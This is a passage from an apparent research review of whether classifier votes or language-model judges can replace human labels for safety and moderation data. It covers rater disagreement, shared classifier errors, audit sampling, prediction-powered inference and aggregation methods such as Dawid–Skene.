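| OLMo2 (13B) | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Requiring agreement helped the OLMo2 students, but the larger Qwen3 students did worse with it than with a random selection. Agreement may favour easy questions, from which a strong student learns little. The trust function did better for every student in the table and nearly matched training on correct labels.

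Even before training, these students were far more accurate than their teachers (43.1% for OLMo2 and 52.6% for Qwen3), so outperforming the teachers is not evidence that the training worked. Part of the gain may also come from practice with the question format. An OLMo2 model of the same size as the teacher rose from 43.1% to 49.0% when trained on randomly selected teacher labels, almost matching the 49.6% it reached with correct ones.

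The trust function also had information that a vote lacks, because it was trained on questions with known answers. Those questions came from a different test, though, and the function became less reliable when the type of task changed. A safety team could try the same approach, but it would first need trustworthy labels showing when its voters were right. The voters' own confidence is a weaker guide. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only a teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

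### Relabelling word senses

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) examined whether models trained on machine labels merely imitate the labeller. They studied the task of choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence. For $866, they had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, a standard training collection, and it changed 21.3% of the labels. They then retrained three older systems, changing only the labels, and scored them on two human-labelled test sets.

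| System | Original test labels: before → after | Corrected test labels: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5, the labeller | 85.4% | 91.8% |

Philippov and colleagues argue that imitation can't explain these gains, because people labelled both test sets before GPT-5.5 existed. They also checked whether the new labels had pushed the systems towards each word's most common meaning, and found the opposite. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in a less common sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others.

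This is good evidence that the new labels were better for training, but it does not rule out imitation, because copying a more accurate labeller would also raise a system's score on human labels. All three systems outperformed their earlier versions, but GPT-5.5, their labeller, still scored higher on both tests. Counting how often the systems repeat GPT-5.5's mistakes on the test sentences would show how much they had copied.

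A second relabelling, by Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, produced similar gains. For each part of speech, the two models also changed labels at almost the same rate, which the study takes as a sign of faults in SemCor. The rates could also match because the models make the same errors, but the improved scores suggest that most changes were corrections.

### Tests on safety classifiers

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested a related idea on safety data. They gave a small classifier 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts from WildGuard's training set and let it label the rest. Of the labels it produced, it trained only on those that passed a confidence test. One method, MultiMatch, gave the classifier three output layers and took account of whether they agreed, much like a vote within a single model.

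| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's test set | F1 on OpenAI's moderation test set |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labelled prompts | 0.748 | 0.531 |
| 200, plus self-labelled prompts | 0.795 | 0.589 |
| 2,000 labelled prompts | 0.828 | 0.659 |
| 2,000, plus self-labelled prompts | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| All 77,000 labelled prompts | 0.870 | not reported |

The rows with self-labelled prompts show MultiMatch trained with reworded versions of the prompts. With 2,000 labelled prompts, self-labelling closed two-thirds of the gap to full training on WildGuard's test but lowered the score on OpenAI's test. Confident self-labels can therefore raise scores on familiar material and lower them elsewhere. The experiment does not show whether a model can correct errors that several existing classifiers share, because the extra labels came from the classifier being trained.

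SafeAtlas Guard comes closer. It was trained on guard models' votes and outscored two of those models on tests from other datasets, which suggests that a model trained on votes can beat individual voters. The result is weaker evidence that it corrected the voters' mistakes, because those tests overlap with the data used to calibrate its labels.

Researchers could test this more directly by training a model on the votes and having people independently label new items of the kinds that voters tend to get wrong together, such as counter-speech and coded insults. The researchers could then count how many of the voters' shared errors the model repeats. A higher average score would not show that the model had corrected shared errors, because the gain could come from correcting scattered mistakes alone.

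## Are human labels a better standard?

Human labels have two advantages over classifier votes. People make partly different mistakes from classifiers, and some people have the authority to decide what counts as harmful. But people often disagree about what is safe, and they can be wrong even when they agree.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently raters give the same answer, and *validity* is how often that answer is right under the policy. Kappa measures only reliability, and people can share mistakes just as classifiers do. For example, the 15 web professionals in Dooskin's study agreed moderately well with each other but hardly at all with the real outcomes.

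*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually large number of human safety ratings, and its main set has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After the team removed 19 careless raters, 104 people in the United States remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. Another 104 people like them would rarely reverse the majority's label, yet that label differed from the one given by Google's own safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

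The experts write Google's rating guidelines, so their labels are probably the better guide to Google's policy. The crowd's labels are a better guide to what these groups of Americans find unsafe. Adding raters to the crowd would make the estimate of those groups' views more precise, but it would not make it a measure of Google's policy.

Raters can also agree because they misread the task in the same way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) found that some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even if the chatbot responded safely. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last response. If three such raters label the same refusal, they will all agree on the wrong label. The instructions may have contributed to this error. The rating screen highlighted the last response, but Aroyo and colleagues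 describe several of the questions as asking what "the conversation" contains.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that teams can raise their agreement scores by removing annotators who often disagree. This makes the labels more reliable, but it makes them more valid only if the removed annotators were wrong.

### How often people disagree

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.3 million real decisions by volunteer moderators to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities over five years. Disputed cases, in which at least two moderators took contradictory actions, accounted for 13.54% of the actions, or about one in seven.

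Many of these disputes were between a person and a bot. A bot took part in 46% of them, so disputes among people alone made up about 7% of the total. (Alipour and colleagues also write that bots produce 87% of disputes, which fits their other figures only if it refers to disputes that involved a bot.)

Even the 7% is only a rough guide to how often people disagree. It includes some routine corrections, such as restoring a thread after removing it temporarily. But the logs record a dispute only if a second moderator stepped in, so they miss cases where a colleague would have disagreed but never looked. The logs also come only from communities that chose to publish them, and most of these communities discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

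Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as the correct one. In 11,587 pairs of contradictory human decisions, the moderator who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but senior moderators may simply have more power to overrule others.

People disagree with existing labels more often on hard items. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, which combines WildGuard's training and test data. The students used WildGuard's harm categories and did not see the original labels, most of which came from GPT-4.

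| Result | Share of all relabelled prompts |
|---|---|
| Same label | 72.5% |
| Changed from safe to unsafe | 15.2% |
| Changed from unsafe to safe | 12.3% |

The paper's figures are shares of all prompts, although one sentence reads as if 15.2% of the *safe* prompts changed. The figures add up to 100%, and the subgroup results confirm this. The change from safe to unsafe affected 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise a request or try to trick the model, and 7.0% of the others. Adversarial prompts made up 70.1% of the selection, so the weighted average is 15.2%.

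Ferrao and colleagues chose difficult prompts, to which a group of three classifiers gave a probability of harm between 35% and 65%, so these figures do not mean that 27.5% of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. In the audit by Rao and colleagues, which was not limited to difficult prompts, people agreed with 92% of the prompt labels.

The students were not always right when they changed a label, either. On prompts that more than one of them labelled, their kappa was 0.55. If they labelled about half of those prompts "unsafe", they agreed with each other on roughly 78% of them, only slightly more than the 72.5% on which they agreed with the original labels. Of the 1,275 prompts, 1,050 had a label from only one student, and a second student would probably have changed some of those labels back.

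### Why people disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task, which calls for better instructions. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for a clearer policy. Or the raters may hold different values, in which case someone has to decide whose values should count.

To find the causes, the team listed the concepts in each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a refusal by the chatbot. They then learned a short set of rules that approximated each rater's labels, and compared these rules with ones learned from the experts' labels. Some raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of correcting a harmful statement. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts called both kinds of response safe, but the policy did not clearly cover either case.

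Safety judgments also differed between groups of raters. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the response unsafe and older raters tended to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while those with a high-school education or less did not. These examples show that a majority label can depend on who is in the rater pool, though each is a single conversation and neither shows that age or education caused the difference.

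Two other studies help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. In HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) measures how much these highlights overlap between pairs of annotators, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted the same words and still disagreed about the label, which suggests that they noticed the same language but applied different standards to it.

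*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, shows that careful review can remove many other disagreements, but probably not all of them. Depending on the question, annotators initially gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers as agreement when both were right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of a comment, and the annotators usually accepted these readings as reasonable.

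### Disagreement as information

Researchers traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how researchers came to challenge this practice. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later found that disagreement about textual inference persisted as more ratings came in, which random mistakes alone could not explain.

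Other work links disagreement to annotators' identities and experience. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. In another study, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on ordinary crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote will usually overrule them.

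Davani and colleagues cite several studies of toxicity classifiers' bias against African-American English, a bias mentioned earlier for Perspective. Aroyo and colleagues cite a later study in which African-American raters and LGBTQ raters scored toxicity differently from people in neither group.

Davani and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from each annotator's labels instead of the majority label. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. Their model had a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, and it took a majority vote only at the end. Its F1 on the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Where the outputs disagreed, the annotators had tended to disagree too, so a moderator could use the model to find disputed posts.

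On a dataset of emotions, however, the same method beat ordinary training for only two of six emotions, partly because many annotators had labelled too few examples. With only the 53 most active annotators, it beat ordinary training for four of the six.

DICES addressed the shortage of ratings by having every rater judge every conversation, and it balanced recruitment by age and ethnicity. However, *PluriHarms* (2026) points out that DICES did not deliberately select conversations on which people were likely to disagree.

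Recent work also questions whether demographic groups are the best way to describe raters. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that a rater's moral values and individual habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. Values and habits are expensive to measure, so demographics remain a useful substitute. *The Consensus Trap* cites a finding that changing the members of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions.

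### How a majority can erase a minority

Suppose 1,000 posts contain a coded insult. A fifth of the annotators belong to the group it targets, recognise it and mark every post unsafe. The rest don't recognise it and mark every post safe. Each post goes to randomly chosen annotators, and the majority decides the label.

With three annotators, a post is labelled unsafe only if at least two belong to the targeted group, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. Larger panels make that label even less likely.

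| Annotators per post | Posts labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

The group's members judge consistently and agree with each other, but their judgement looks like random noise in the final labels. About 104 posts are labelled unsafe and 896 nearly identical ones safe, depending only on who read them. A model trained on these labels would estimate a 10% chance that such a post is unsafe and classify them all as safe.

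Checking the annotators against the majority would make things worse. On a three-person panel, a member of the targeted group matches the majority on 36% of these posts, while anyone else matches it on 96%. A builder who dropped annotators with low agreement would remove the only people who understood the insult and keep those who agree perfectly with each other.

If the policy bans coded insults, the minority is right about all 1,000 posts. Their consistency does not prove they are right, since a group can be consistently wrong. But the builder can investigate the pattern only if the dataset keeps the individual votes.

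Oesterling and colleagues found signs of the same problem in DICES. For most demographic groups, their method identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority. This would help with coded insults, but because the added rules can only give more reasons to call something unsafe, it would not help a minority whose ordinary dialect other people wrongly flag.

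### Do models agree with people?

Models are least accurate on cases that people disagree about. Alipour and colleagues gave language models Reddit comments and the community's rules, then compared the models' decisions with the moderators' final ones. Llama 70B, the best model, had an average F1 of 0.61 on comments that moderators had not disputed and 0.51 on comments they had disputed among themselves. Half of the disputed comments were eventually approved and half removed, so random guessing would do about as well.

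How well models match people also depends on the question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of five language models with those of three people on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, covering health, finance and everyday life. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person as share of person–person |
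|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 66% |

Task quality concerned requirements that a rater could check, and on that question the models came close to the human level. Mukherjee and colleagues call the other two questions, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, subjective. That description fits linguistic acceptability better, because hallucinations are often a matter of fact. Even so, people agreed on hallucinations no more often than on linguistic acceptability.

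On both of those questions, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. A builder who compared only agreement among models with agreement among people might miss this and conclude that the models could replace the human raters.

Averaging the scores of several models increased their agreement with people. If the study's results are converted to correlations, a single model's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25 for linguistic acceptability and 0.29 for hallucinations. Averaging five models raised these figures to 0.38 and 0.41, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for a third person.

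Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar models would quite match that third person on either question. The gap looks small, but the comparison favours the models because averaging removes their individual quirks and not the single person's. Comparing the models with a panel of five people would be fairer.

The gap was wider in a separate set of medical questions, where raters chose the better of two answers. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at 0.128. The dataset does not identify individual human raters, so it can't show how well people agreed with each other on this task. Neither set measures safety, but judgements about harm often resemble the subjective questions more than the checkable one.

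### How pooled labels can flatter a model

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one *pooled label*, such as the majority or median, and measure how well a model agrees with it. They may then compare that score with how well individual people agree with each other. This comparison unfairly favors the model, because pooling removes some of the individual errors from the label it is compared with, while each person is compared with another individual.

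Suppose people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. A model with the same accuracy and independent errors, like the outside classifier in the earlier example, agrees with the majority of three people on 73.8% of items. The model seems to match people better than they match each other, although it is no more accurate than they are. The right comparison is with a fourth person, who would also agree with that majority 73.8% of the time.

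He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect in software engineering. In one of their three datasets, six people had rated how well each of 400 notes explained the reason for a code change. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also suits ratings on a scale. Notes count as disputed if their six ratings spanned at least two points on a five-point scale.

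| Comparison | All 400 notes | 200 disputed notes |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 appears to beat people when its score is compared with the first row. But compared with the last row, it scores slightly lower on the full set, and its lead on the disputed notes shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant.

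Selecting disputed items creates a further bias. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so their agreement on such items is bound to be low. A judge who played no part in the selection does not have this disadvantage. He et al. demonstrated this on summaries of computer code by putting a human rater in the model's place and using the other two raters to select the disputed items. That rater appeared to beat the human standard by 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for Python programs. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

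Some of GPT-4's advantage on the disputed notes may be real. In a direct comparison, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual raters slightly more than the raters agreed with each other, by 0.07. Across whole datasets, however, the best model from each original study scored below the matched human standard in all nine comparisons, though some differences were small or uncertain. Anyone who tests a guard model against majority human labels can run the same check by scoring each annotator against the others.

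### What human labels add

Human labels are most useful for finding errors that automatic systems share. In 93% of the Reddit disputes that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed a comment and a person immediately restored it. Bots often relied on crude word filters. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a term on the filter's list for a banned topic. A second filter with the same list would have flagged the comment too, but a person can easily see the mistake.

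Many classifiers learned from human labels, so their errors partly overlap with people's. If annotators misjudge a dialect, a classifier trained on their labels may do the same. The models tested in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* agreed with the majority on about 70% of disputed posts, so they may also miss what the majority misses. If people from the same pool check such a classifier, they could miss the errors it learned from them.

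To test whether new human labels were better for training, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts, first with the original WildGuardMix labels and then with the students' labels. Its average F1 on other tests rose from 0.800 to 0.811. This suggests the students' labels were somewhat better overall, even though the students often disagreed. But the gain is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

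People with authority over the policy, such as a forum's moderators or the staff responsible for a company's rules, can also decide what it should be. Classifiers cannot do this by voting. Crowd workers have no more authority over the policy than classifiers do, although their ratings can show the people in charge what users find harmful. If Google's experts decide that a chatbot may change the subject, labels that follow that rule are correct even if a rater dislikes it. Agreement among raters doesn't make a label correct either, since a hundred of them may fail to recognise a coded insult that the policy bans.

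## How can classifier votes be used without being taken as truth?

A dataset builder can use classifiers to label most items and have people label a small random sample, which shows how often the votes are wrong. Other methods are designed to get more information from the human sample or to work without one. Methods that use only the votes cannot find mistakes that all the classifiers share.

### Auditing a random sample

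A basic audit has four steps:

1. Write down the policy that the labels should follow.
2. Draw items at random from each group of votes: unanimously safe, unanimously unsafe and split.
3. Have people label these items without seeing the votes.
4. Calculate the error rate in each group, and weight the rates by group size to get an overall rate.

The sample has to include unanimous items because that is where the shared errors are. Checking only the split items repeats the mistake of discrepant analysis.

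An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. The table also shows the limit when the audit finds one error.

| Items checked | Upper limit, no errors found | Upper limit, one error found | Errors possible in a million items, none found |
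|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 23,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 |

Even a 1% error rate among passed items can be serious if harmful items are rare. Suppose the voters passed a million items and correctly flagged another 50,000. If 1% of the passed items were harmful, the voters would have missed 10,000 of 60,000 harmful items, or one in six.

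An audit of 300 items is still useful. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, 1.3% of the unanimously "safe" items were harmful, compared with 0.1% if the errors had been independent. A random sample of 300 of those items would contain about four harmful ones on average and have a 98% chance of containing at least one. With independent errors, the average would be 0.3. The builder would probably learn that the classifiers share errors, but four examples are too few to show what kinds of content they miss.

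Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller audit in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. They built GuardSet, a collection of more than 208,000 prompts, by converting the labels of over 55 existing datasets to "harmful" or "harmless". One language model wrote an explanation for each label, and another discarded items whose label and explanation did not match. Two annotators then checked 128 items. One accepted every label and the other accepted 127.

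If the 128 items were a random sample, the first annotator's result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.3%, and the second's with a rate of up to 3.7%. Those rates would mean up to roughly 4,800 or 7,600 wrong labels in GuardSet. The error rate could also be higher on harder items. About 41% of the training prompts come from collections of ordinary questions and tasks, such as school mathematics and trivia, where "harmless" is almost certain to be right. A random sample would include about 53 of these, leaving only about 75 items to check the less certain labels.

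The annotators also had to judge whether each explanation fitted its label, so they must have seen the label. That weakens the check, because an auditor who sees "harmless" first only has to decide whether that answer is acceptable, and on a borderline prompt both answers may be acceptable. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports that language models judging whether pairs of records matched were swayed by the label when the instructions revealed it. People may be less easily swayed, but hiding the label has no downside.

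Audits are also fairly cheap. At the $0.083 per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, three people could each label 300 items for about $75, although long conversations would cost more. An audit cannot find errors that the auditors and the classifiers both make, so the auditors should include people who know the dialects and communities in the data. Audits are also a poor way to find very rare errors, because ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 labels and finding no mistakes.

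### Correcting an estimate

The same human sample can correct a figure that a builder calculated from votes, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that are harmful. *Prediction-powered inference* does this by measuring how far the votes are off on average:

corrected rate = votes' rate on all items + (human rate − votes' rate) on the sample.

Suppose the classifiers' votes flag 6.0% of 100,000 chatbot responses. People label another 1,000 responses, drawn at random from the same source, and find 80 harmful ones. The votes flag 45 of those 80 and 17 benign responses, or 62 in total. In this sample, the votes therefore underestimate the harmful rate by 1.8 percentage points (6.2% instead of 8.0%). Adding 1.8 points to the original 6.0% gives a corrected rate of 7.8% for the chatbot.

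To find the margin of error, let *n* be the number of items with votes only and *m* the number with human labels. The variance of the corrected rate is

(variance of the votes) / *n* + (variance of the difference between human label and vote) / *m*.

The first term is tiny when *n* is large. The second is small only if votes and human labels usually match.

| Method | Estimated harmful share | 95% margin |
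|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 6.0% | ±0.1 points |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 8.0% | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.8% | ±1.4 |
| Same, with the votes given less weight | 7.9% | ±1.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.6% | ±2.2 |

The votes alone give a very precise answer that is probably wrong. The method in the fourth row multiplies the votes' contribution by a weight, here about 0.68, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. The unweighted version can be less precise than using the human labels alone, but the version with the best weight never is.

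The last row shows an older method from medical statistics. It uses the human sample to estimate how often the voters catch harmful items and pass benign ones, then uses those estimates to correct the rate of harmful items given by the votes. In this example it does worse than ignoring the votes, because it relies on a catch rate estimated from only 80 harmful responses. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the older method in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations.

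The savings are limited, however. In the example, the votes make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,600. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the votes and the truth. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, ρ² is at most one half. The votes can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many items the judge labels.

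A model's score on a safety benchmark is the share of its responses that are safe. If a chatbot responds safely 97% of the time, voters must therefore be right on more than 97% of its responses before they could save more than half of the human labels. Many panels would not be that accurate. In the worked example, the voters are right on 94.8% of responses and the chatbot is safe on 92%, so the limit does not apply, but the voters still save less than half of the labels.

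Dorner and colleagues found similar results with real models. On multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The gain was somewhat larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no. This is a good reason to keep classifiers' scores as well as their flags.

A highly accurate classifier may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 5% of responses are harmful and a classifier flags a random 5%, it classifies 90.5% of all responses correctly and its overall flag rate matches the true rate of harm. But its votes carry no information about which responses are harmful, so just as many human labels are needed as without them.

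The correction also has to be measured on the same kind of material it is applied to. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it evaluates, so they don't generally carry over from one AI agent to another. A correction measured on one chatbot's responses may be wrong for another chatbot whose harmful responses are more subtle.

Because every guard model in a benchmark classifies the same items, one set of human labels can correct all of their scores. In the earlier example, system A matched the consensus on 95% of items and system B on 90%, although B was more accurate. On a larger benchmark with the same rates, correcting the scores with 1,000 randomly chosen human labels would on average lower A's to 89% and raise B's to 94%, each with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. B would then usually rank ahead of A.

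Prediction-powered inference corrects averages but leaves individual labels unchanged. It can show that the classifiers miss too many harmful responses without showing which ones, so it is useful for reporting a rate or scoring a system but not for cleaning a training set.

### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

If people cannot label a sample, a builder can try to work out from the pattern of votes which voters are reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed the standard method for medical records, where several observers may record different answers for a patient and the true one is unavailable. The procedure usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a software manual, sets out:

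1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item, using the votes, each voter's estimated error rates and how common each label is.
2. Re-estimate each voter's error rates, treating those probabilities as the truth.

The procedure stops when the estimates settle. It improves on a majority vote when some voters are much better than others, because it gives the better ones more weight. But it assumes that the voters' errors are independent among items with the same true label.

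That assumption fails in the blind-spot example, where all three voters missed the same 100 of the 1,000 harmful items. The table shows what the Dawid–Skene procedure would estimate from the expected votes.

| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 901 |
| Share of harmful items each voter misses | 20% | 11.1% |
| Share of benign items each voter flags | 5% | 4.9% |
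| Harmful items that all three voters pass | 101 | 1 |

The procedure treats the 100 blind-spot items as benign, so its estimate of how often the voters catch harmful items is nearly twice the true rate. Its estimates exactly reproduce the expected numbers of items with zero, one, two and three flags, so the builder could not detect the error from the votes alone.

Real data show the same weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports that, for most pairs of models judging film reviews, Dawid–Skene underestimated how often both models accepted a false claim. This weakness may also partly explain why estimating error rates from votes helped Kohli's panel of nine models so little.

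Newer versions account for voters that tend to agree with each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a term for each pair of voters, which can differ between the two labels, so that redundant agreement counts for less. It shows that ignoring dependence between voters can give the wrong label with near-certainty, even if every voter's error rates are known.

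Suppose five classifiers are each right 80% of the time, half of the items are harmful, and three of the classifiers are copies of one model. The copies flag an item and the other two classifiers pass it. If we count five independent votes, the odds are 4³ to 4², or 4 to 1, that the item is harmful. If we correctly count the copies as one vote against two, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is benign.

Modelling dependence between classifiers can correct for copies of the same classifier, because the copies agree with each other even when the other classifiers disagree with them. But it can't identify a harmful item that the whole panel misses, because that item receives exactly the same votes as an obviously benign one. The builder needs information from outside the votes to tell the two apart.

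### Counting shared contradictions

One such source is logic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes a way to prove that two models share errors without any human labels:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true.
2. Ask each model about the two claims separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

If a model accepts the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also the claim that 61 is the greater of the two, one of its answers must be wrong. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs of claims where this happens is the minimum rate at which the two models accept the same false claim.

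The count misses shared errors when at least one model answers consistently. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those pairs, they also accept the true claim, which exposes the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the count leaves them out. If both reject it, their answers look exactly like two correct answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* proves that answers to the claims cannot give a higher guaranteed minimum number of shared errors without further assumptions.

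How many shared errors the contradiction count catches depends on why the models fail. In tests of 15 open models, it initially caught 71% to 98% of these errors on at least three of the four datasets, largely because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers removed that bias, it caught 30% to 78%. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of the claims false.

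The study did not test safety labels, but a builder could adapt the method by asking each prompted model whether a message breaks the policy and, separately, whether it complies. If two models output yes to both questions about the same message, they share an error. The method would not work with most guard models and moderation services, because they return a single verdict rather than two answers that could contradict each other.

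It would also miss the most worrying errors. Classifiers that don't recognise a coded insult will answer yes when asked whether it complies with the policy and no when asked whether it breaks the policy, which is consistent but wrong. A high count is therefore a good reason to distrust a panel, but the count can't justify trusting one, even when it is zero.

### Checking what the voters agree on

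Many moderation systems send items to people when classifiers disagree. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, propose also checking agreements if the voters have a record of sharing mistakes. Their panel of three small language models decides whether to accept factual claims. The method works as follows:

1. Collect false claims of a known type, and record which ones each model wrongly accepts.
2. Calculate the average correlation between the models' mistakes.
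3. Divide the rate at which all three accept a false claim by the rate expected from independent errors.
4. Call the panel high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and the excess is statistically significant.
5. If the panel is high-risk, recheck every claim that its majority accepts by giving the same models a trusted reference text. Claims that the majority rejects stay rejected.

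The table shows the results for claims in which the researchers had changed a number, such as a date.

| Method | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Model calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Recheck only disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Recheck what the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Rechecking the claims the panel disagreed on left 20.1% of the false claims accepted, all of them by unanimous vote. Rechecking the accepted claims instead removed those false claims with about the same number of calls. But it could not recover true claims the panel had rejected, so it accepted far fewer true claims than a full check did.

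Votes from stronger models still needed checking. Of 190 false scientific claims, all contradicted by published abstracts, the small models accepted about 40, including 10 unanimously. A panel of much larger models accepted 44, including 21 unanimously. Rechecking these with the full abstracts reduced the total to two.

The gains in Zhou and Lin's method come from the recheck rather than the risk measure, which only determines whether to recheck. Whenever the method rated a panel high-risk, it did exactly the same as rechecking every accepted claim. Rating a panel safe doesn't guarantee that it is, and the rating can go out of date. When the researchers replaced the false claims with a type missing from the original test, an apparently safe panel accepted up to 42.9% of the new ones.

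The method also needs good references. With a crude search tool in place of the trusted texts, the panel still accepted only about 2% of false scientific claims, but the share of true ones it accepted fell from about 60% to 30%. References don't expose every error. The panel accepted 13.8% of false claims that contradicted themselves, even though it checked all of them against reference texts.

In safety labelling, the equivalent of a reference is whatever the classifiers lacked, which might be a photograph missing from a text-only classifier's input, a passage of the policy, or a person who knows the dialect. The main difficulty is the cost of human labelling, because most items in a typical safety dataset receive a unanimous "safe" vote. In the blind-spot example, checking all of those items would mean labelling 78% of the data by hand.

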